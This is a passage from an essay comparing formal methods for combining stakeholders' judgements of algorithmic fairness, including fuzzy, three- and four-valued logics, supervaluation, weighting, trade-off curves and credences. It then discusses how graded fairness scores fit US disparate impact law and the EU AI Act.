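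It is unclear how much people would exaggerate in practice. Participants in Luo and colleagues' studies of credit programs had no stake in the result, whereas a company whose product is being assessed has a large one, as does an applicant who wants a job.

### Whether affected people should count for more

The people a system affects have the strongest claim to extra weight. They bear the consequences of a wrong verdict, and they may know about effects that a developer never sees. They are also easy to outvote, because a company can usually send more representatives to a meeting than rejected applicants can.

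Even with equal weights, whoever selects the panel influences the result. Adding two more managers who rate discrimination at 0.1 would lower the panel's mean from 0.46 to 0.36 and its median from 0.3 to 0.2. With s at 0.8, the program would then count as completely fair if the median were used.

Giving extra weight to the people affected requires deciding who they are, which is hard when applicants from groups A and B are competing for the same jobs. The size of the weight is also hard to justify, and a small change in it can move the median a lot. If each applicant counts as 1.4 people, the panel's median stays at 0.3, but if each counts as 1.6, it rises to 0.8 and the fairness falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

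The case for giving some people's judgements extra weight also depends on the statement. Applicants have no special authority on a group's share of the population or on whether chance could explain a gap, but they have a much better claim to be heard on how serious the gap is. A panel could therefore use a census for s and a statistician's judgement for F, and give the applicants more say over e.

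It could also report the affected people's ratings separately. In the panel of five, the applicants' median rating is 0.85, which corresponds to a fairness value of 0.35, and the others' median is 0.2, which corresponds to a fairness value of 1. Anyone who wanted to approve the program would then have to explain why the higher fairness value should prevail.

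## Would another formal method represent stakeholders' views better?

A single fuzzy score can hide disagreement among the people whose views it combines. Some other formal methods record conflicting answers without averaging them, and others help people choose a system before they agree on what is fair. A dispute about lending shows how the methods differ.

A bank's model approves 60 per cent of applicants from group A and 45 per cent from group B, a gap of 0.15. The bank tolerates a gap of up to 0.2, an applicants' association tolerates up to 0.1, and the regulator has not decided.

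In Łukasiewicz logic, a tolerance of 0.2 means that s is 0.8, and a tolerance of 0.1 means that s is 0.9. The model's fairness is then 1 for the bank and 0.95 for the association. The association considers the model unfair, yet 0.95 sounds like near-complete approval. If the two parties average their values of s, the tolerance becomes 0.15 and the fairness becomes 1, so the association's objection disappears. The regulator has not decided on a value of s, so its score could be anything from 0.85 to 1.

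### Three truth values

The simplest alternative adds a third truth value, "undecided", to true and false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* explains, Stephen Kleene introduced a logic of this kind in 1938 to reason about computations that may never give an output. Its rules match classical logic except when a part is undecided:

| X | Y | X and Y | X or Y |
|---|---|---|---|
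| True | Undecided | Undecided | True |
| Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| False | Undecided | False | Undecided |

The negation of an undecided statement is also undecided.

In the lending case, "the model is fair" is true for the bank, false for the association and undecided for the regulator. "All three accept the model" is false, whatever the regulator decides. "Most of them accept the model" is undecided, because it depends on the regulator's answer. The method shows when a missing answer matters without requiring anyone to invent a number for the regulator.

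How to treat undecided statements is a design choice. In the stricter version that Dmitri Bochvar used, any compound statement with an undecided part is undecided. "All three accept the model" would then be undecided even though the association has already refused, and a regulator could prevent any verdict by saying nothing.

Kleene's logic shares a weakness with fuzzy logic. The regulator will find the model either fair or not fair, but in Kleene's logic the statement "fair or not fair" is undecided when both halves are undecided. A pooled record would also be ambiguous, because logicians read the third value either as "neither true nor false" or as "both true and false". An "undecided" in the record could mean that nobody has answered or that people have given opposite answers.

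### Four truth values

Belnap-Dunn logic separates these two situations. A statement is "true" if people have only affirmed it, "false" if they have only denied it, "both" if some have affirmed it and others have denied it, and "neither" if nobody has done either. For the lending model, the bank's and the association's answers together give "both", while the regulator's answer alone gives "neither".

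Nuel Belnap imagined a computer that collects information from users who may contradict one another. It cannot safely use classical logic, in which a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose the bank enters "the model is fair" and "the model does not use age", and the association enters "the model is not fair". The computer can infer "the model is fair or it uses age" from the bank's first statement. It can then combine this with the association's statement to conclude that the model uses age, which nobody has claimed. In Belnap-Dunn logic, the last step is invalid because the computer has also been told that the model is fair.

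The table gives the rule for "and":

| and | True | False | Neither | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | True | False | Neither | Both |
| **False** | False | False | False | False |
| **Neither** | Neither | False | Neither | False |
| **Both** | Both | False | False | Both |

Surprisingly, the conjunction of "neither" and "both" is "false". Suppose the bank and the association disagree about whether the approvals are fair, and nobody has examined the interest rates. "The approvals and the interest rates are fair" then has the value "false" by definition, because the association has denied one part and nobody has affirmed the other. But someone who saw only this value would not learn that the bank disagrees with the association or that the interest rates still need checking.

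The rule can also indicate a conflict where there is none. The bank may think the approvals are fair and the interest rates are not, while the association thinks the opposite. Each claim of fairness then has the value "both", and so does their conjunction, even though both parties reject it. The court with the contract and the breach faced the same problem, and leaving out numbers does not solve it.

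The value "both" also doesn't show how many people are on each side. A 99-to-1 split gets the same value as a 50-50 split. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values*, even four values are too few once sources can report conflicts. If one regional panel reports "true" and another reports "both", a national office needs another value to record exactly what it received, and it would be easier for the panels to forward the original answers.

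### Keeping every definition

Supervaluation applies ordinary two-valued logic to each definition in a list of acceptable ones. A statement is "super-true" if it is true under every definition, "super-false" if it is false under every definition, and otherwise neither. Bas van Fraassen coined the term "supervaluation" in 1966, and Fine used the method for vague words as an alternative to degrees of truth.

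With the bank's and the association's limits as the two definitions, the results depend on the gap as follows:

| Gap in approval rates | Bank's limit (0.2) | Association's limit (0.1) | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| 0.15 | Fair | Unfair | No verdict |
| 0.25 | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |

The method does not settle whether the actual model is fair, but it still supports some conclusions about it. "The model is fair or it is not" is super-true because it holds under each definition. "If this model is fair, a model with a gap of 0.12 is fair too" is also super-true. For two identical models, "one is fair and the other is not" is super-false, and this result does not require the special choice of "and" that fuzzy logic needed.

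A better report would give the set of definitions on which each statement is true. "And" then keeps only the definitions that the two sets share. If the approvals are fair only on the bank's definition and the interest rates only on the association's, the sets don't overlap, so "both are fair" is false. This is the correct result, where the four-valued logic gave the wrong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Hartry Field as saying that supervaluations also use degrees, but "Boolean" ones. These degrees are sets instead of numbers, and two sets can't always be ranked.

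Somebody still has to decide which definitions to admit, and each added definition may leave more models without a verdict, but never fewer. If a new party insists on a gap of exactly 0, the model with a gap of 0.08 no longer gets a favourable verdict. If another party accepts a gap of any size, no model can be super-unfair.

Some lists make a favourable verdict impossible. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out that no algorithm can satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive rate parity together. Predictive rate parity, the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, requires a given prediction to be equally reliable for every group. The conflict arises when the groups have different repayment rates. If a model approved the same share of each group, and the repayment rates among approved applicants and among rejected applicants were the same in both groups,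 the groups' overall repayment rates would also be the same.

Tolerances help somewhat. If 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B would repay, the approval rates of an error-free model would differ by 0.2, which is just within the bank's limit but outside the association's.

The primer also gives the example of a company telling a judge that "we have mathematically proven it is fair", when the proof covers only one of the definitions. Logicians call a statement "sub-true" if it is true under at least one acceptable definition. By this weaker standard, "the lending model is fair" and "the lending model is unfair" are both sub-true. Supervaluation prevents the company from picking whichever definition suits it, as long as the company did not write the list of acceptable definitions.

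### Weighting the measures

None of these logics says how to build a better model. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, instead let stakeholders weight several fairness measures and train a model on the result. They define eight measures by combining three choices:

- whether to compare groups' averages or pairs of individuals
- whether to treat existing differences between groups as legitimate, and so compare people of similar merit, or to treat them as the result of systemic inequality
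- whether to look at everyone's predictions or only at those of people who turned out to have the predicted outcome, such as repaying a loan.

Each measure is a ratio between the disadvantaged and the advantaged group, with 1 as parity. Training minimises

average prediction error − λ × (w₁R₁ + … + w₈R₈),

where the R's are the ratios, the w's are the stakeholders' weights, and λ sets the importance of fairness relative to accuracy. As printed, the formula rewards a ratio above 1, which would mean a disparity in the other direction. Using the smaller of R and 1/R would prevent this.

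One of their case studies uses an American medical survey to predict who will need at least ten medical visits in a year. Healthcare providers want similar patients who really need frequent care to get similar predictions. Public health officials want average predictions to be equal for white and non-white people. The table shows three compromises:

| Weights (providers, officials) | Providers' measure | Officials' measure | Accuracy |
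|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 84.7% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85.1% |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 85.4% |

From the top row to the bottom, the providers' measure falls by 0.15 while the officials' rises by only 0.03. Equal weights therefore do not produce an equal compromise, and the parties would do better to negotiate over the results than over the weights. If both insisted on at least 0.8, for example, the first two rows would be acceptable and the last would not.

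Weights can also have unexpected effects. On the COMPAS data, raising the weight on equality between racial groups eventually worsened both that measure and the other one in the comparison. Rahman and colleagues plan to investigate why.

Another reason for caution about the COMPAS results is that one of the model's inputs seems to reveal the outcome it was meant to predict. Without any fairness term, the model was about 97 per cent accurate, whereas the network that Greco and colleagues trained on COMPAS data reached 63 per cent. With equal weights, the model scored 0.70 on the measure assigned to public safety advocates and 0.92 on the one assigned to civil rights organisations, but these scores may be a poor guide to how a realistic predictor would perform.

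The stakeholders in both case studies are imaginary. Rahman and colleagues used earlier literature to assign each of them one measure, and they leave user studies to later work.

Weights are of little use for the lending dispute. The bank and the association use the same measure, and its ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 whatever its weight. They disagree about a limit, and the formula doesn't include one.

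### Seeing the trade-offs first

*First-See-Then-Design* instead shows stakeholders what is attainable before they choose. Its method calculates the bank's profit and the applicants' benefit under many possible lending rules. Like the Osaka group's search for classifiers, it drops a rule if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The remaining rules form a curve, and stakeholders choose a point on it.

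How much fairness costs a bank in profit can depend heavily on how fairness is defined. On the German Credit data, with a separate cut-off for each group, a rule that aims to help the worse-off group can preserve about 98 per cent of the bank's maximum profit, while eliminating the difference between the groups' benefits leaves less than 75 per cent. A regulator that chose a definition without seeing these figures could impose a far larger cost than it intended.

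The range of choices also depends on the kind of rule. A lender can approve borderline applicants with a probability that rises with their score, instead of rejecting everyone just below a cut-off. The researchers measure the share of the area between a poor outcome and an ideal one that the available rules cover. When the aim was equal benefits, randomising increased this share on the German test data from 0.63 to 0.96 with separate cut-offs, but only from 0.29 to 0.31 with a shared one. When the aim was to help the worse-off group, randomising made almost no difference. The gain needs to be substantial, because a bank would have to explain to a rejected applicant why somebody with the same score got a loan.

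Suppose the bank in the lending dispute could choose among these versions of its model:

| Gap in approval rates | Profit, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% |
| 0.15 (the current model) | 99% |
| 0.10 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 85% |

The bank might accept the version with a gap of 0.10, because it costs only two percentage points of profit and satisfies the association. The dispute would then end without either side changing its view of what is fair. If profit dropped to 85 per cent at 0.10 instead, the curve would show both sides that they were arguing about whether the smaller gap is worth that much lost profit.

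The curve is only as reliable as the costs and benefits it is based on. The researchers chose these values themselves and acknowledge that stakeholders may dispute them. A bank knows roughly what a default costs, but the value of a loan to an applicant is much harder to estimate.

If the parties cannot agree on a point, they could vote. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for recommender systems, such as those that suggest hotels. A software agent would rank the options on behalf of each stakeholder, and a voting rule would combine the rankings. The paper presents this as a concept and has no results yet.

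### Probabilities for definitions

The undecided regulator may believe there is a correct limit but be unsure what it is. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) describes it as uncertainty about questions of value, such as whether utilitarianism or deontology (an ethics of duties) is correct, rather than questions of fact. Credences, which are degrees of confidence that behave like probabilities, can express this uncertainty.

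If the regulator has a credence of 0.6 in the bank's limit and 0.4 in the association's, its credence that the model is fair is 0.6. This amounts to supervaluation with a weight on each definition, and it gives an answer where supervaluation gives none.

Credences can have exactly the same values as fuzzy degrees of membership. If the regulator thinks the right limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.2, its credence that a model is fair falls in a straight line from 1 at a gap of 0.1 to 0 at a gap of 0.2. A membership function for "fair" could follow the same line. The two still differ when we combine statements, because fuzzy logic calculates the degree of "A and B" from the degrees of A and B by a fixed rule, and no such rule works for credences.

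Choosing an option on the basis of credences requires a decision rule. The usual one is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, adding the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. In an example from *Accounting for Context* (2026), a robot chooses between two rooms. The left room scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while the right room scores 0 under utilitarianism and 3 under deontology. The credences vary with the option, so the credence in utilitarianism is 0.2 for the left room and the credence in deontology is 0.4 for the right. The total is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the left room and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the right, so the robot goes right.

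The result depends on the scales as well as the credences. If the deontological score for the room on the right had been 0.4 instead of 3, the robot would have gone left, and it is unclear what would make either score correct.

The lending case has the same difficulty. Suppose the regulator thinks the model has a 0.6 probability of being fair, and that blocking a fair model does 1 unit of harm while using an unfair one does 2. The expected harm is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from blocking the model and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from using it, so the regulator should block the model even though it thinks the model is probably fair. If both mistakes were equally harmful, the regulator should allow it.

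van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, considers this rule for the related question of when people may impose risks on others. Nobody seems to have published a version that puts credences on definitions of fairness.

Credences also suit the regulator better than the bank and the association, neither of which has any doubt to express.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What people supply | Is disagreement visible? | Can it guide training? | Can a lay person check it? |
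|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy logic | Degrees of truth | Only if each party's score is separate | Yes, outside the tolerance | The arithmetic, but not easily the effects of choosing a logic |
| Three values | Yes, no or undecided | Yes, if each party's answer is separate | No | Yes |
| Four values | What they affirm or deny | Yes, but not how many people disagree | No | Mostly, though some combinations are surprising |
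| Supervaluation | A definition and its limit | Yes, if the list accompanies the verdict | Only as a limit to meet | Yes, one definition at a time |
| Weights | The importance of each measure | Not in the final model | Yes | The resulting measures, but not the effect of the weights |
| Trade-off curves | Costs and benefits, then a choice | Yes, until they choose | Yes | The options, but not easily the assumptions |
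| Credences | Probabilities and the harm of each mistake | Not after averaging | Yes, if the harms are comparable | The arithmetic, but not the probabilities |

The advantage of fuzzy logic is that it can give training both a direction and a stopping point. Suppose the bank reduces the gap from 0.15 to 0.12. The three-valued, four-valued and supervaluation results don't change, but in Łukasiewicz logic the bias by the association's standard falls from 0.05 to 0.02. It reaches 0 at a gap of 0.10. A weighted measure also registers the improvement, but it keeps rewarding further reductions after the association is satisfied.

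For a single limit, this advantage is small. A programmer could get the same result without fuzzy logic by subtracting 0.1 from the gap and ignoring negative values. Fuzzy logic becomes more useful when a definition has several vague conditions, because its formula states how to combine them and people can reuse it elsewhere with new values.

Even then, the choice of logic matters. Suppose the association agrees to count the gap as bias only to the extent that differences in income do not explain it, and gives "income does not explain the gap" a truth value of 0.5. In Łukasiewicz logic, the bias drops from 0.05 to 0, so a partial explanation removes all of it. In Product logic, with s at 0.9 and discrimination at 0.25 (one minus the ratio of 0.75), the same explanation halves the bias from about 0.23 to 0.11. That seems more reasonable, but Product logic has no built-in tolerance.

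The bank can combine fuzzy logic with a list of definitions. Supervaluation also works with valuations that are not two-valued, so researchers could calculate the fuzzy score under each party's definition and publish every score: 1 for the bank, 0.95 for the association, and between 0.85 and 1 for the regulator until it decides. They should print each party's plain verdict next to its score so that nobody mistakes the association's 0.95 for consent.

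## Can a graded verdict be used where the law asks for yes or no?

A bank that publishes a fairness score for every party still has to decide whether to use its model. A regulator either allows the model or blocks it, and a court either finds unlawful discrimination or doesn't. Somebody therefore has to turn the score into a decision, usually by setting a cut-off.

### A cut-off on the score

The hiring program, with selection rates of 60 and 40 per cent, has a fairness of 0.9 in Łukasiewicz logic when s is 0.9. Suppose the company uses any program that scores at least 0.9. This one passes, but if it had selected 39 people from group B instead of 40, it would have scored 0.89 and failed. Graded truth values were supposed to avoid sudden changes like this, but the cut-off brings them back when the score is turned into a decision.

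The cut-off is also a limit on the gap in another form. In Łukasiewicz logic, fairness is at least c whenever

e ≤ (1 − s) + (1 − c).

The largest acceptable gap is 0.2 when s and c are both 0.9, or when s is 0.8 and c is 1. In Product logic, fairness is all or nothing, so the cut-off has to apply to the bias. If s is 0.9 and the company accepts a bias of up to 0.18, discrimination can be at most 0.2, which again matches the four-fifths rule.

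Supporters of the framework can reply that the new cut-off is on a scale people have discussed. That is an improvement on a borrowed figure, but stakeholders who discussed s and e may not have discussed c, and whoever sets c can undo their choice. If stakeholders agree on an s of 0.95 because they will tolerate a gap of only 0.05, a company that then sets c at 0.85 accepts gaps of up to 0.2.

The simplest protection is to require a fairness of 1 in Łukasiewicz logic, so that s alone determines the limit. Scores below 1 would still be useful before and after the yes-or-no decision. An inspector with fifty programs to check could start with those that score lowest. After finding a breach, an authority could impose a larger penalty for a fairness of 0.3 than for 0.95. European law on AI already requires penalties to be proportionate. If the penalty varied gradually with the score, a small error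 in the score would change the penalty only slightly.

### What the four-fifths rule does in law

Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that machine-learning researchers have turned this rule of thumb into a "disparate impact metric", as if failing it meant breaking the law. In court, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Regulators with limited resources use the rule in employment cases outside court, but courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance.

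Comparing the ratio of two groups' hiring rates with 0.8 and testing whether the gap is statistically significant can easily give different verdicts. If a company hires 6,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 5,700 of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.95, but chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times. With only five applicants in each group, a ratio well below 0.8 could easily be due to chance.

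A plaintiff who shows a significant gap must also link it to a particular practice. The employer can then argue that the practice serves a business need, and the plaintiff can answer that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Even showing the gap requires judgement about which population to use for comparison. Watkins and colleagues imagine a complaint about too few women among the firefighters who serve Brooklyn. The comparison could be with the people of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and some real cases have failed because the comparison population was too broad.

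The search for alternatives is particularly hard to express as a score. In lending, regulators may ask for evidence that a model is the least discriminatory of those that provide enough value, and a bank that finds a less discriminatory one that also does so has to use it. A gap of 0.15 might therefore be acceptable until somebody builds an equally useful model with a gap of 0.10. The free statement F could be "a less discriminatory model would provide enough value", but its truth value would change with every new model.

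The metric also differs from the rule it came from. The guidelines divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, whereas the metric divides the minority's rate by the majority's. If a company hires 40 per cent of the majority and 60 per cent of a minority, the rule gives 0.67 and flags the disparity, but the metric gives 1.5 and doesn't. Discrimination in Product logic avoids this mistake because it always divides the smaller rate by the larger.

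### Changes in American policy

The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate impact since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give its enforcement a low priority. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reported for Courthouse News on a legal opinion that the Justice Department released on 9 June 2026. The department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone. On its reading, the law prohibits only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", and employers would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.

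Other agencies have made similar changes:

- In July 2026 the Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule, according to ABC News (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*. It will treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional.
- The Federal Trade Commission has given up such cases too, a change that Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, reported in August. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* gives the commission's reasons: these cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.
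- The EEOC has voted to propose ending employers' reports on the make-up of their workforces, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*.

The doctrine still applies, since Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts, and workers can still sue. But Law360 reported that the EEOC has proposed rescinding its old hiring guidelines. If those include the 1978 guidelines, rescinding them would remove the official source of the 20 per cent margin. Researchers who adopted the margin because it was official would then need another reason to use it.

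The new policy also creates a problem for fairness formulas in general. If liability depends on likely intent, a court must judge how likely it is that somebody meant to discriminate. The value e measures unequal outcomes, so it can be evidence of intent but cannot replace that judgement. A company that retrains its program until the gap between racial groups is within the stakeholders' tolerance might be accused of making decisions based on race, and the stakeholders' agreement would be no defence.

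### European law and context

European Union law prohibits indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. The legislation doesn't specify how large the disadvantage must be. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that this omission is deliberate. European law has no fixed, uniform framework for testing AI systems, and judges interpret the law's requirements in the context of each case. Wachter and colleagues conclude that automating non-discrimination in Europe may be impossible.

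This partly supports Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, who also want the acceptable disparity to depend on the setting. A judge might accept a gap of 0.2 from an eyesight test for pilots but not from the same test for office workers. The framework can represent this difference by using the same formula with different values.

However, a judge can change more than the values. After hearing both sides, the court may decide that the company compared the wrong groups, measured the wrong outcome or offered a justification that nobody had considered. In the framework, these decisions would change the property M, the comparison group or the statement F, which may be part of the definition that experts wrote in advance. A questionnaire completed before the dispute cannot reflect facts that emerge during it.

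The argument is therefore an objection to using a formula as the final verdict, but not to using one to prepare evidence. A company has to decide whether to use a program long before any court considers it, and a formula can inform that decision. Wachter and colleagues want to build fairness into automated systems as far as possible while leaving contextual interpretation to the courts.

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compares fairness measures with the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice and finds that the normative assumptions in both are often implicit. Writing down a value for s would give a court at least one assumption to examine.

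### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many programs for hiring and credit scoring. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* gives the amended text on data. Developers must:

- examine their data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination
- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases
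- address their design choices and their assumptions about what the data measure
- use data with suitable statistical properties for the people and the setting concerned.

The article sets no numerical threshold for fairness. The technical standards meant to support the Act could still set one, since a system that meets them counts as complying with the corresponding requirements. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one such standard, on quality management.

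The delay is one reason that the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias | Already applies |
| Data duties for hiring, credit and the Act's other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Data duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
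| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems that are on the market before these duties apply to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting the duties.

The permission in the first row matters because nobody can calculate the gap between ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity. The amendment extends it from developers of high-risk systems to the organisations that use them, and to other AI systems. An organisation may process such data only if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. It must delete the data afterwards and may not give other parties access, so a panel of stakeholders could see the groups' selection rates but not check the sensitive records behind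 them.

### Who answers for a fairness of 0.6

Suppose a company's program hires 70 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. The company uses Łukasiewicz logic with s at 0.9, gets a fairness of 0.6, and approves the program because its cut-off is 0.5. A rejected applicant could question several choices:

| Choice | The company's version | An alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership | s = 0.9 | s = 1 | Fairness 0.5 |
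| Logic | Łukasiewicz | Product | Fairness 0 |
| Rates to compare | All applicants | Qualified applicants (say, 80% and 50%) | Fairness 0.8 |
| Cut-off | 0.5 | 1 | Fairness 0.6, but the program fails |

Few applicants would realise how lenient the cut-off is. By the earlier formula, it allows a gap in hiring rates of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so the company would approve a program that hired 70 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B. The company should publish this limit next to the score, because applicants can judge the limit without knowing fuzzy logic.

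The score of 0.6 is also easy to misread as a probability, because courts in civil cases normally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. The score is a degree of truth by the company's own standard. The company also has a motive to adjust that standard after seeing the result, since setting s to 0.5 would raise the same program's fairness to 1.

A useful record would therefore state who chose the logic, the rates, s and the cut-off, their reasons, and who disagreed. It should also show that all four were chosen before anyone calculated the score. The AI Act requires developers to document high-risk systems clearly enough for authorities to assess compliance. The logic and the value of s could reasonably count as design choices or assumptions. The cut-off may not count, particularly if the company using the program chose it, rather than the developer.

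Applicants have a more limited right to information. Under Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, people can ask the organisation that made a decision to explain the AI system's role and the decision's main elements, if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that such explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 concerns the individual decision, whereas the score describes how the program treats groups, so an applicant may learn why the program rejected them without learning who chose s.

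An equality body, a public authority that enforces non-discrimination law, has a better chance. Under the amended Act, it can request documentation from the authority that supervises AI products, and that authority must get it from the company if necessary. The documentation has to be machine-readable, so the equality body could recalculate the score with other values. *Section 4*, a guide to the Act's remedies, also lists a right for applicants to complain to the supervising authority themselves.

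### Writing a law in Basic Logic

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos suggest that researchers could write new fairness laws in Basic Logic and let people's beliefs in each setting guide the interpretation. They leave this to future work, but the AI Act's duty to examine data for bias is short enough for a trial. For each possible bias b, we need four statements:

- H(b): b is likely to affect people's health and safety.
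- R(b): b is likely to harm fundamental rights.
- D(b): b is likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.
- X(b): the developer has examined the data for b.

The duty then becomes

for every b, (H(b) or R(b) or D(b)) → X(b).

Here "or" takes the largest value, and "for every b" takes the smallest. Suppose the data may be biased against group B, with H at 0, R at 0.6 and D at 0.7. The developer has compared selection rates but not error rates, so X is 0.5. The condition therefore has a value of 0.7, and the developer has met the duty to degree 0.5 in Gödel logic, 0.71 in Product logic and 0.8 in Łukasiewicz logic.

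The formula has the advantage of requiring only a light examination of a bias that matters little, because X has to be only as true as the condition. But if the developer ignores a bias whose condition has a value of 0.1, the result is 0.9 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0 in the other two, and nothing in the Act indicates which is right.

The translation also leaves the hardest legal questions unanswered. D depends on what EU law prohibits, which courts decide in context, and the translation uses a single letter for this whole problem, which Wachter and colleagues describe. "Likely" refers to a probability, so someone would have to supply a membership function specifying the degree to which a probability of 0.4 counts as likely. Under the Act, the examination matters "especially" where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, but Basic Logic has no connective for emphasis.

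A more serious fault is that a developer who lists no possible biases counts as having wholly met the duty, because "for every b" has nothing to check. The fuzzy framework's definition of bias had to avoid the same problem when nobody from a group applied. A supervising authority would have to supply the list, or at least add to it.

The duty is to examine the data, so even a perfect translation would not measure fairness. A developer could meet this duty in full by thoroughly examining badly skewed data, although the separate duty to mitigate bias would still apply. A program could also have a fairness of 1 even if its developer never looked at the data.

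The exercise still helps people who write or apply a law, because it shows them which terms need a definition and who has to supply the list of biases. They can get that benefit without assigning truth values. An authority deciding whether a developer broke the law would learn more from a description of what the developer examined and left out than from a compliance score of 0.71.
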